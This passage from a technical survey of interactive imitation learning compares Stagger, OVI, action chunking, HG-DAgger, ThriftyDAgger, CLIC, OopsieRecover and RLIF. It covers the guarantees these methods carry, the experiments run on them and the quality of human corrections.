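The comparison so far assumes that a demonstration takes the same teacher effort as an attempt in which the teacher labels every state. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) instead measures teacher effort per labelled state. Its algorithm, Stagger (short for State-wise DAgger), repeatedly runs the current policy for one attempt, asks the teacher for the right action at one randomly chosen state from that attempt, and updates the policy.

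In the ice example, a 1,000-step demonstration records 1,000 actions on a single drive. If that drive is icy, 999 of them repeat what the first one showed. Stagger spreads 1,000 labels over 1,000 drives, so it is far more likely to encounter ice.

With realizability and a deterministic teacher, Li and Zhang prove that after N labels Stagger's shortfall is at most about

μT log B / N

N recorded state-action pairs make up only N/T demonstrations, so cloning on them has a guarantee of RT log B / N. Suppose one label takes the teacher as much effort as recording C pairs. With the effort of giving N labels, the teacher could instead record CN pairs, which tightens cloning's guarantee to RT log B / (CN). Stagger has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ.

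With T = R = 1,000 and μ = 5, the threshold is 1,000/5 = 200 recorded pairs per label. Suppose there are a million candidate policies and the goal is a shortfall of 10, or 1% of the total reward. Stagger's guarantee requires about 6,900 labels, while cloning's requires about 1,380 demonstrations, or 1.38 million recorded pairs. A car that makes 20 decisions a second records 200 pairs in 10 seconds, so in theory labelling is better than collecting more demonstrations if the teacher can judge one state in much less than 10 seconds.

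Next to a cliff, where one mistake can lose all the reward, μ = R and the threshold is 1. Labels then have no advantage, since Li and Zhang assume that a label costs at least as much as a recorded pair. The same is true when the only reward is 1 for success at the end and a single wrong action can ruin the attempt.

Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated robots, Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, with T = 1,000 and trained networks as teachers. When a label cost the same as a recorded pair, Stagger learned faster and more steadily than cloning. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains on Ant and Hopper were small. Li and Zhang suggest that interaction would still be worthwhile on Walker2D if a label cost three times as much as a recorded pair.

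An advantage of two or three times is much smaller than one might expect from a threshold of 200. The threshold compares two worst-case guarantees, and cloning does much better on these robots than its guarantee, as the Walker2d results of Foster and colleagues also show. The proof also covers only discrete actions, while these robots have continuous ones. Finally, the analysis doesn't count the resources used by the learner's attempts, which is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real robot, running a whole attempt to obtain one label could take more resources than the labeling itself.

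### Demonstrations first, then labels

Most projects have some demonstrations before anyone corrects the learner. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, Warm-Stagger, discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations and then runs Stagger on those that remain. Its guarantee is nearly as good as the better of the guarantees for learning from demonstrations alone and running Stagger alone, and in some problems the combination is far better than either method.

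In one example, a walker follows a cliff edge where any wrong step is fatal. Now and then the walker drifts onto a safe slope beside the edge, and the teacher knows the way back from every point on the slope. A wrong step there leads to a rest area, where a walker who doesn't know the exit stays for the rest of the attempt. The teacher never enters the rest area, so no demonstration shows how to leave it.

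A clone has to learn every point on the slope to avoid getting stuck. Stagger's early policies haven't learned the edge, so they fall off and collect few labels there. Warm-Stagger learns the edge from demonstrations and needs only a few labels to learn the exit. In a problem with S states, Warm-Stagger matches the teacher with about S/T demonstrations and a fixed number of labels. Cloning can still lose most of the reward after a number of demonstrations proportional to S, and Stagger can still lose most of it after a number of labels proportional to TS.

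In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and T = 100, eight demonstrations before labelling began were enough to clearly beat both demonstrations alone and labelling alone with the same total annotation budget. Two demonstrations were too few, because the learner still had to explore the edge. On the simulated robots, when one label counted as two recorded pairs, Warm-Stagger with a suitable share of demonstrations did better than either method alone.

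### When the learner cannot represent the teacher's policy

Realizability often fails in practice because the learner is a smaller network than the teacher or has less information. Foster and colleagues found that the extra factor of T can then return to cloning's guarantee, even if the best available policy disagrees with the teacher on only a small share of steps. The factor does not return if that policy is also close to the teacher under a stricter measure that compares whole attempts.

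They also describe a two-step task in which interaction helps for a reason unrelated to the horizon. The teacher's first action follows a complicated random rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A clone has to learn the rule, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction, which takes only a handful of attempts.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turned this idea into a general result. They require that the learner can represent the teacher's *value function*, Q(s, a), rather than the teacher's policy. This is the Q*(s, a) of DAgger's proof, measured in reward instead of cost. The value function can be much simpler than the policy. Suppose a driver passes obstacles on the left or the right depending on what is on the radio. To copy the policy, the learner has to model the radio, but to represent the value function, it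 only has to learn that both sides are equally good.

The shortfall can be written in terms of these values:

shortfall = Σ expected [Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, learner's action)], for t = 1 to T

where s is the state that the learner reaches at step t. The sum runs over the learner's states, so a method that uses it has to know what the teacher would do there. The algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), works through the task one time step at a time, much like forward training.

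1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and collect states at step t.
2. Ask the teacher for an action in each of those states.
3. Among the candidate value functions, find the one that most favours the teacher's actions over the learner's.
4. Raise the probability of the actions that this function rates highly, and return to 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, average the policies from all rounds and move on to step t + 1.

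The true value function is one of the candidates, so if the gap between teacher and learner is small under the least favourable candidate, the true gap must be small too. Unlike in AggreVaTe, the teacher supplies only actions, not long-run costs.

The number of labels needed for the guarantee depends on how many candidate value functions there are, regardless of how complicated the teacher's policy is. But that number grows faster with the horizon than DAgger's, and in the general case halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by 16.

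Viano and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from demonstrations alone, the number of demonstrations has to grow with the number of states, even in two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions. Suppose a road forks and both branches can lead to the goal, but the teacher always turns left. The right branch has a second junction, and because the teacher never goes there, no demonstration shows the correct exit. A policy based only on values rates the two branches equally, so it turns right half the time and then picks the wrong exit half the time. It fails a quarter of its attempts however many demonstrations it has seen. Asking the teacher to label the correct exit at the second junction would solve the problem with a single label.

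A learner could also solve it by copying the left turn. But if there are thousands of starting points, each with its own arbitrary choice, the learner has to see nearly all of them. Despite the impossibility result, demonstrations suffice if the teacher's own behaviour already covers the states that matter, though Viano and colleagues do not expect this to hold often. Knowing only the reward function is not enough, even with interaction, because it does not show which actions lead to the rewarding states.

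To test the theory, Viano and colleagues trained progressively smaller learners, from 64 units per layer down to 2, on four small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Cloning used 10 demonstrations, and the interactive methods used 10 rounds of labels. At 64 units, cloning and DAgger both did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still did well with 2 units per layer. An earlier value-based method that used only demonstrations also got worse faster than OVI.

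DAgger's decline shows that corrections alone did not make up for a learner that was too small. OVI's advantage came from combining corrections with a goal that the small network could represent. However, the experiments used small tasks and a simplified version of OVI, with one policy for all steps, that the proof does not cover. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for language models, where small models often learn from much larger ones.

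*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of learning from solvers for planning and scheduling problems, includes a case study with a different kind of mismatch. Cloning and DAgger each received 4,000 simulated episodes. DAgger reached lower costs with every type of teacher, and its advantage was largest when the teacher had full information that the learner lacked. This fits the theory, since realizability fails in that case. But interaction also took more computation, more than doubling the training time with one of the teachers.

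### Continuous actions

The analysis by Foster and colleagues is based on whether the learner and teacher choose the same action. They almost never do when the action is a continuous steering angle. If the teacher steers by 3 degrees and the learner by 3.01, the actions differ even though the error is tiny. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. The guarantee for discrete actions therefore gives no useful bound for such problems.

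Continuous problems can be much worse. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems that are stable both when left alone and when the teacher is in control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. They proved that if the learned policy is smooth and has no memory, its error can still grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The result holds for every way of learning such a policy from demonstrations alone.

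The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. With example numbers, a small deviation in the first system would grow by a factor of 1.4 per step on its own, but it also affects a second variable that pushes it back, so it dies out. The demonstrations cover only the second variable, and the teacher's control of that variable cancels the push. A learner that copies this control also cancels the push, so it has to correct the deviation itself. If its response is *a* times the deviation, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + *a* in the first system and by −0.9 + *a* in the second.

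The teacher knows which system it is in and uses a = −1.4 or a = 0.9 accordingly, which removes the deviation at once. The learner cannot distinguish the two systems, so its best compromise is a = −0.25, which multiplies the size of the deviation by 1.15 at each step in both. An error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in 50 steps. A single teacher label for a state with a deviation would identify the right response.

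This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues found no such growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. But when Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their own difficult system, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error when deployed rose. Even random actions did better than the learned policies, because the system was stable when left alone.

### Remedies that need no corrections

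*Richer policies* can be exceptions to the result for stable systems. A policy with memory can use the system's response to its last action to identify which system it is in. A policy can also alternate between two responses, or choose between them at random, so that the right one soon removes the deviation. In the simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than a plain network.

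*Action chunks* are sequences of actions that the learner carries out without checking the state after each one. In the same simulation, chunks of 4 or 8 actions improved the diffusion policy further and stopped the exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth whenever the system is stable by itself. During a chunk, the learner cannot amplify its own errors by reacting to them, and the system's stability damps them. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only chooses target positions and a fast built-in controller moves the arm there.

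Chunks may owe much of their practical success to helping policies with short memories imitate teachers whose actions depend on earlier events. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests on robot tasks with policies that saw only the last two observations. Carrying out long chunks helped when the teacher's actions depended on earlier events, as human actions usually do. When the teacher used only the current state, looking again after every action worked best or nearly best. On a furniture-assembly task, changing the type of teacher affected the best chunk length much more than reducing compounding errors with a variant of DAgger did. Policies with a long enough memory did not benefit from long chunks.

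Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that chunks helped when the teacher used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this experiment had too little training data, or that keeping only the successful attempts of a teacher that failed about 30% of the time made the demonstrated behaviour depend on history. In a stable system, chunks are an easy first remedy, but they make the robot slower to react.

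*Spread-out demonstrations* work even when the system is unstable by itself, as long as the teacher can stabilise it. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in errors if the teacher's states are spread widely and smoothly enough. Zhang and colleagues showed how to get a similar effect by adding random noise to the teacher's actions as they are carried out and recording what the teacher does to recover. This resembles Pomerleau's shifted camera images, but the teacher supplies the corrections during the demonstration, so nobody has to label the learner's own attempts.

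On HalfCheetah, this noise did about as well as methods that return to the teacher repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, it did better than DAgger, whose learned policies gave the teacher poor attempts to label. However, the artificial pushes in the driving tests by Gao and colleagues showed that noise does not cover every kind of mistake.

### When the teacher has to provide something new

When demonstrations contain no noise, any method that learns from them alone can fail on an unstable system. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this for systems that only the teacher's control keeps stable. Whatever policy the learner uses, even one with memory, its error can double at each step until it reaches a ceiling, so it can grow about 1,000-fold in ten steps. Extra noise-free demonstrations reduce the initial error but do not slow its growth. The teacher then has to show what to do away from its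 usual path, either through corrections or through noisy demonstrations.

Games with several players raise a similar difficulty. A player's strategy has to hold up when an opponent changes theirs, which may lead the game into states that no demonstration contains. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that cloning makes the best possible use of demonstrations in this setting, but that the number it needs depends on how well the demonstrations cover such states. In their grid-world experiments, cloning failed to learn. Their interactive algorithm explores the game before it asks the teachers for actions. Halving its error takes about four times as much data, compared with 256 times under the best earlier guarantee.

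The table lists which method has the advantage under each set of assumptions. Cloning uses the teacher's ordinary demonstrations unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Assumptions | Cost measure | Who wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, deterministic teacher, realizability, one policy for all steps | Whole attempts | Neither in general | Foster and colleagues |
| The same, but a separate policy for each step, and small μ | Whole attempts | Interaction | Foster and colleagues |
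| Discrete actions, deterministic teacher, realizability, one policy for all steps, and small μ | Single labels, each worth C recorded pairs | Interaction has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ | Li and Zhang |
| The learner can represent the teacher's value function but perhaps not its policy | Number of teacher actions | Interaction, with OVI | Viano and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, system stable by itself | Number of demonstrations | Cloning with long enough action chunks avoids exponential error; smooth policies without memory can fail | Zhang and colleagues; Simchowitz and colleagues |
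| Continuous actions, system stable only under the teacher's control | Number of demonstrations | Cloning can fail; noisy demonstrations or corrections are necessary | Simchowitz and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Several players, demonstrations that miss the states an opponent can force | Amount of data for a given error | Interaction | Freihaut and colleagues |

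## When should a person take over from a robot, and how good are the corrections?

DAgger's original protocol is hard for human teachers because people steer partly by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds and adjusting, which they cannot do while the learner has control. Most work with human teachers has therefore changed the protocol so that the person takes control for a while and then gives it back. A person or an algorithm then has to decide when to switch, and the learner still depends on how good the person's corrections are.

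### Labelling while the robot has control

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, ran into this problem when they used DAgger to train the small forest aircraft that Bagnell later described. The drone flew forward at a constant speed, and a linear controller set its sideways velocity from the camera image. After the first round, the pilot watched the video and moved a joystick that had no effect on the flight. The pilot could easily choose left or right but had trouble judging how far to turn without seeing the drone respond, and often turned too much, which the learner could then copy. The labels improved when the video included a line showing roughly where the current command would take the drone.

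The pilot also reacted late. If the drone suddenly swerved toward a tree, the pilot took a moment to move the joystick, and the labels for that moment were wrong. The pilot instead labeled recordings afterwards, played back at a third of the original speed.

A third difficulty had no such fix. DAgger also needs labels from the states just before a crash, but the pilot sometimes took over or forced a landing to save the drone, so the most dangerous states were missing from the data. Ross and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays inside the region the pilot allowed.

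After three rounds of training with these aids, the drone flew about 40 metres between failures in dense forest, compared with about 80 for the pilot. In a park with fewer trees, it flew about 50 metres between failures, while the pilot flew more than 220 without hitting anything. Over 60% of the failures in the park came from the camera's narrow view or from branches and leaves that were hard to see, so better labels would probably have prevented only some of them.

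The drone flights did not compare corrections with the same effort spent on ordinary demonstrations. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) made this comparison in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, with ten people and a robot arm that had to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each person first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts in two rounds. To label an attempt, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how far and in which direction the robot should have moved. Networks trained on all 60 demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, while networks trained on the first 20 demonstrations and the 40 labelled attempts succeeded in about 40%.

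Some of the difference arose because the robot's mistakes left the arm in positions from which it had to back up or turn sharply, and the network fitted these movements less well than the direct paths in the demonstrations. The labels were also a poor record of what people do when they have control. Five of the participants performed the task again and then tried to reproduce their own movements through the labelling screen. The correlation between their movements and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm, where 1 would be a perfect match.

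In simulations on 100 random grid worlds with an error-free computed teacher, DAgger clearly beat learning from demonstrations when the learner was a linear model that could not represent the teacher's policy. The two methods did equally well with large decision trees, which could represent it. This agrees with the later result of Foster and colleagues that corrections have no general advantage when the learner can represent the teacher's policy. In another simulation, correct labels hurt the learner, because its early mistakes took it into a region where the robot was four times as heavy, and a single linear policy could not fit the right responses for both regions. Cloning succeeded because the demonstrations never entered that region.

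The study with people was small and had only two rounds of labelling, but it shows that errors in human labels can outweigh the benefit of collecting labels in the states the learner visits.

### When the person decides

Letting the teacher carry out a random share of the actions, as DAgger does when β is above zero, creates a different problem for people. The car then obeys the driver's steering only some of the time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that drivers experience this as a delay between the wheel and the car and may start to overcorrect. HG stands for human-gated, which means that the person decides who has control:

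1. Train a first policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive while the person watches.
3. When the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take control and steer it back to safety.
4. Record the person's actions as labels, but only while they have control.
5. The person hands control back, and the policy continues.
6. After several attempts, add the new labels to all the earlier data and retrain.

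Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars about every 30 metres. All the methods started with 10,000 labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay had spoiled the driver's labels.

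Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car that drove among simulated obstacles. In the first 5,000 recorded samples of the test, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21% closer to human steering than DAgger's, by a measure of the overlap between the two distributions. They warn that the real-car data are too few to establish a difference.

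The takeovers also showed where the policy was unreliable. The learner was an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task, and Kelly and colleagues used the networks' disagreement about the right action as a measure of doubt. They logged the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of the entries. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often when it started in states above this threshold as in similar states below it.

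HG-DAgger gives the person full control during each correction, but someone has to watch the robot the whole time. The method is unsuitable for tasks where a person can't recognise danger and respond quickly.

### When the robot asks

*Robot-gated* methods let a program decide when to request help, so that one person can do other work or look after several robots. An early example, SafeDAgger, predicts how far the learner's action would differ from the teacher's and switches to the teacher when the predicted difference is large. Because this can cause frequent switching, *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) modified the method to reduce it. The number of switches fell by an average of 60% across three simulated control tasks, with no loss in the quality of the policy. On a robot handling fabric, the number of switches also fell by 60%, and the success rate was 60% higher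 than SafeDAgger's.

The number of switches matters because each one interrupts the person. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, write the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers in an attempt, L is the time lost in switching to the person and back, and I is the average length of a takeover, with both times measured in steps. Suppose each switch takes up 50 steps. Four takeovers of 20 steps have a burden of 4 × 70 = 280, while two takeovers of 40 steps have a burden of 2 × 90 = 180, although both provide 80 corrective actions.

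ThriftyDAgger requests a takeover if its estimate of either *novelty* or *risk* is too high. Novelty is the disagreement among policies trained on different samples of the person's data. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the current policy will reach the goal, with later success counting for less. ThriftyDAgger learns to estimate this chance from records of which states led to success.

Some situations are risky even though they are familiar to the robot, so a test for novelty would miss them. A robot that brings a fork to someone's mouth may have seen that position many times, but it still has little room for error. The predicted difference between the robot's action and the person's, which SafeDAgger uses, is also an imperfect guide to when a person should take over, because a difference that is harmless while the gripper moves through open space can ruin a grasp.

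The user sets a budget for requests for help. If the budget is 5%, each threshold is the value that 5% of the states in the robot's past attempts exceeded. The robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of past states. This return threshold is stricter than the one for requesting help, so the robot doesn't regain control as soon as the risk falls slightly.

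| Method | What starts a takeover | What ends it | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Chance, with probability β at each step | Chance, at the next step | The teacher's labels for every state |
| HG-DAgger | The person sees an unsafe state | The person hands back control | Demonstrations and the person's actions during takeovers |
| ThriftyDAgger | High novelty or high risk | Close agreement on the action and low risk | Demonstrations and the person's actions during takeovers |

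In ThriftyDAgger, the records of the robot's own driving also help to train the risk estimate, although the policy never copies them.

Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots inserting pegs while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next-best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved people's performance on the concentration task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%. Participants had fewer interruptions, took fewer corrective actions and reported less mental load and frustration. When robots could still request help after training, they succeeded in every test, in the simulation and in cable routing with a real robot. Because a person could help in these tests, the results do not show that the robots could do the tasks alone.

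### What late takeovers leave out

Human gating requires the person to pay constant attention, even when the robot needs nothing. Under robot gating, the person is interrupted and has to work out quickly what is happening in a scene they were not watching. Robot gating also depends on the program's estimates, so if the program wrongly rates a familiar state as safe, the robot will not request help. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, makes the related point that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety.

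Both kinds of gating also leave gaps in the data. Suppose a car begins to drift at step 100 and the driver takes over at step 130. DAgger would have recorded a label for each of those 30 steps, when a slight turn of the wheel was enough. HG-DAgger records nothing until step 130, when the car needs a sharp turn. If this happens repeatedly, the learner gets many examples of sharp corrections and few of the small adjustments that would have made them unnecessary. DAgger's proof requires the missing labels, so it does not cover this case.

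The unlabelled steps are still informative, since the person presumably found something wrong with the last few before taking over. Some methods penalise those steps. How much a method can learn from a takeover, or from its absence, depends on how consistently people step in.

### When people correct, and when they don't

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found that they do not. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes, and could push the arm to another target at any time. The arm headed for the right hole in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. The participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but its planned paths were fixed in advance.

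| | Robot right in 25% of attempts | Robot right in 75% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they assumed people would trust a competent robot more and leave it alone. They suggest that people instead held the competent robot to a higher standard and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail.

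The timing fits this explanation. When the arm took short, efficient paths, people corrected the competent robot when an average of 14% of the path remained, and the incompetent one when less than 5% remained. The timing tests treated corrections as independent, although many came from the same person, so the difference is less certain than their results indicate.

The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts, so a miss rate of 11.3% means each person let about five failures pass. A learner that treated a lack of intervention as approval would record all five as good behaviour. A robot early in its training resembles the incompetent robot. If people treat it the same way, they will miss the most errors and step in latest when it has the most to learn. The study did not test this directly, since the robot never improved. People did, however, miss fewer corrections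 in the second half of the session.

Wang and colleagues found that the way the robot moved had no significant effect on how often people missed a correction or made an unnecessary one. Some participants saw *legible* motion, in which the arm exaggerates its early movement toward the goal so that an observer can guess where it is going. Others saw motion that at first headed toward the wrong holes. With only ten people in each combination of competence and motion, the study could have missed a modest effect.

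### One correction, many acceptable actions

Even a well-timed correction is rarely the single best action. A person's hand shakes, the controls are imprecise, and several actions may be equally good. Standard training still treats the corrected action as an exact target, so a flexible model can learn the accidental details of each correction. Some training methods also lower the probability of every other action, including good ones close to the target.

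*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a correction should instead define a set of acceptable actions, which includes the person's action and excludes the robot's. In the circular version, the set contains every action within a certain distance of the person's, for example half the distance between the robot's action and the person's. Suppose the robot moves its gripper at 2 centimetres per second and the person corrects this to 6. Half the difference is 2, so speeds from 4 to 8 are acceptable. If the robot later tries 8 in the same state and the person corrects it to 5, the new set runs from 3.5 to 6.5. The two sets overlap from 4 to 6.5.

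The method, called CLIC, trains the policy to give more probability to actions in these sets. It starts from the probabilities the policy already gives to actions and raises or lowers them according to how well each action fits the set. Since the policy stays close to what it already does, an imprecise correction is less likely to pull it far in the wrong direction.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. When the teacher's actions were accurate, circular CLIC succeeded in 97% of tests on average and HG-DAgger in 78%. When they added random noise that grew with the size of each correction, circular CLIC's success rate fell to 93% and HG-DAgger's to 17%.

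HG-DAgger's simpler network could explain part of that difference, but two other comparisons suggest that how a method uses corrections also matters. A diffusion policy trained on exact targets scored 96% with accurate corrections, about as well as CLIC, but fell to 34% with noisy ones. On a can-picking task, a version of CLIC with a simple network fell from nearly 100% to 80%, while HG-DAgger fell from 99% to 3%.

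Sets also allow people to give less precise feedback, such as "faster" or "further left". If someone nudges the robot from 2 centimetres per second to 3, and the robot later learns to move at 5, the old target of 3 would slow it down. The set of speeds above about 2.5 would still be correct. For this kind of feedback, CLIC uses a cone of actions opening in the indicated direction, and it succeeded in 93% of the simulated tests. The circular version failed in all of them because a small circle around a nudge does not contain the best action. The designer therefore has to know what kind of correction the person is giving.

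Li and colleagues had a human teach a robot to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. CLIC succeeded in 80% of attempts from ten difficult starting positions, compared with 30% for a diffusion policy trained on the same data. A version of CLIC trained only afterwards, on the recorded corrections, did about as well as the interactive version. All the methods had the same corrections, so the advantage here came from how the learner interpreted them.

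### Corrections for vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It can attempt many tasks without further training, but it often repeats the same failure, such as knocking a mug against a coffee machine. Fine-tuning it on takeovers, as in HG-DAgger, can require tens to hundreds of them, and the model may still fail when the objects move.

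Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, try to extract the reason for a correction so that it applies in new situations. The person takes over, fixes the problem, hands back control and explains the correction in a sentence, for example that the mug should stay clear of the machine. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, picks out the relevant objects, and tracking software follows them as sets of points in three dimensions. The vision-language model then writes a short program with this structure:

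cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant, for example while the mug is near the machine, and 0 otherwise. The correction cost might rise as the mug gets closer to the machine. The task cost keeps the robot moving toward its goal, and λ sets its weight.

The system then checks the program against the recording. Together, the gate and correction cost must score the moments before the takeover higher than the person's correction, and the score just before the takeover must be high enough to trigger a response. If the program fails a check, the vision-language model revises it, up to a fixed number of times. If the score rises above the trigger level while the robot is running, the system samples several short action sequences from the VLA, whose weights never change, predicts how each would move the objects, and carries out the one with the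 lowest cost.

Bahety and colleagues tested OopsieRecover on three tasks with a real robot arm, using three to six corrections per task. The robot completed 61.0% of the task stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In simulation, with five to eight corrections per task, fine-tuning on the takeovers helped when the robot started from the same positions as in the corrections, but not with new object positions or new scenes. OopsieRecover's improvements carried over to both. On the coffee-mug task, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28% with at least as many.

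This comparison favours OopsieRecover in some respects. Its corrections came with an explanation in words, which ordinary fine-tuning cannot use, and in simulation it predicted the effects of actions with the simulator's own physics. But words alone were not enough to generalise, since a method that wrote its costs from the task description, without any corrections, also failed. A method that used a vision-language model to rewrite the robot's actions before each takeover failed to generalise too, because the new actions were often inaccurate.

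OopsieRecover can represent only corrections about where things are and how they move, so it cannot include a rule about how hard to grip. It also selects from actions that the system samples, so even a correct program cannot help if none of those actions would avoid the failure. A program that passes the checks fits the recorded corrections but may still not match what the person meant.

Robot hands with many joints remain difficult for all these methods, because the person has to control the hand well enough to show the correction. Welte and Rayyes found few applications of interactive imitation learning to such hands. They consider touch feedback to the teacher crucial for fine movements, but only a small share of the recent work they surveyed was on interfaces that provide it.

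## How can a takeover be used as a reward instead of an action to copy?

A learner that copies corrections can become about as good as the person who gives them, but nothing trains it to become better. If the person moves the robot slowly because the controls are awkward, the learner moves slowly too, and it copies clumsy corrections as faithfully as good ones. *Reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries different actions and learns which ones bring more total reward, does not have this limit, because the agent can learn behaviour that no person has shown it. It needs a reward, which a takeover can supply. People usually step in because they dislike what the robot is doing, so the learner can treat each takeover as a penalty and look for behaviour that avoids it.

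### The takeover as a penalty

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into an algorithm called Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback. They point out that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, if a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, a learner that copies the driver learns to brake hard, when it would be better to learn to stay out of that situation.

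As in HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over. Each step then gets a reward:

r(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = −1 if the person takes over at step t, and 0 otherwise

The robot receives a penalty for its last action before a person takes over. This penalty is the only reward, so nobody has to define success at the task. All the steps, including the person's own actions, go into the dataset, and the learner retrains on it after each round.

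Suppose a robot arm is carrying a peg to a hole. It tilts the peg at step 2, lowers it at steps 3 and 4, and at step 5 the person takes over and straightens it. The rewards for steps 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 0 and −1. HG-DAgger would record only the person's actions from step 5 on. RLIF also estimates the value of the earlier actions, using a *discount factor* γ that gives later penalties less weight. With γ = 0.9, tilting the peg at step 2 is worth 0.9² × (−1) = −0.81. If the robot keeps the peg upright at step 2 in another attempt and nobody steps in, that action is worth 0. The robot learns to prefer keeping the peg upright, although the person never demonstrated this or identified step 2 as the mistake.

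### When the learner can exceed its teacher

For a learner to exceed its teacher in this way, the teacher has to be a better judge than performer. Luo and colleagues built this into their simulations by giving each teacher a policy for acting and a separate value function, Q_ref, for judging. The teacher took over with a probability β of about 0.95 whenever

Q_ref(s, teacher's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action) + δ

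and with probability 1 − β otherwise. The tolerance δ is how much worse the learner's action can be before the teacher reacts. The table compares RLIF with two methods that copy the teacher. Scores for the simulated walkers are scaled so that a reference expert gets 100, and scores for the robot hand that turns a pen are success rates in percent.

| Task | Teacher's own level | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
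|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker2d | about 110 | 109 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker2d | about 20 | 103 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 25 | 20 |

With weak teachers, the copying methods mostly stayed near the teacher's level, while RLIF far exceeded it. Copying could match RLIF when the teacher was strong. HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF, when the strongest Walker2d teacher took over at random times and controlled 85% of the steps.

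The large gains came from the timing of the takeovers. When the weakest Walker2d teacher took over at random, RLIF scored 19 instead of 103. When the takeovers followed a value function learned from a poor policy's data, it scored 34. In the main comparison, the teacher judged when to take over at close to expert level even when it acted poorly, so the takeovers carried information that its actions lacked. The DAgger variants did not get that information because their takeovers depended on how far the learner's action was from the teacher's.

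Luo and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let the *gap* of a policy be how far its expected total reward falls below the best possible. Then

gap of RLIF ≤ min(gap of the judge's policy, gap of the teacher's policy) + δε/(1 − γ)

where ε is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the teacher or the judge, whichever is higher. The matching bound for DAgger contains only the teacher's gap, so RLIF's guarantee is better when the judge is better than the teacher.

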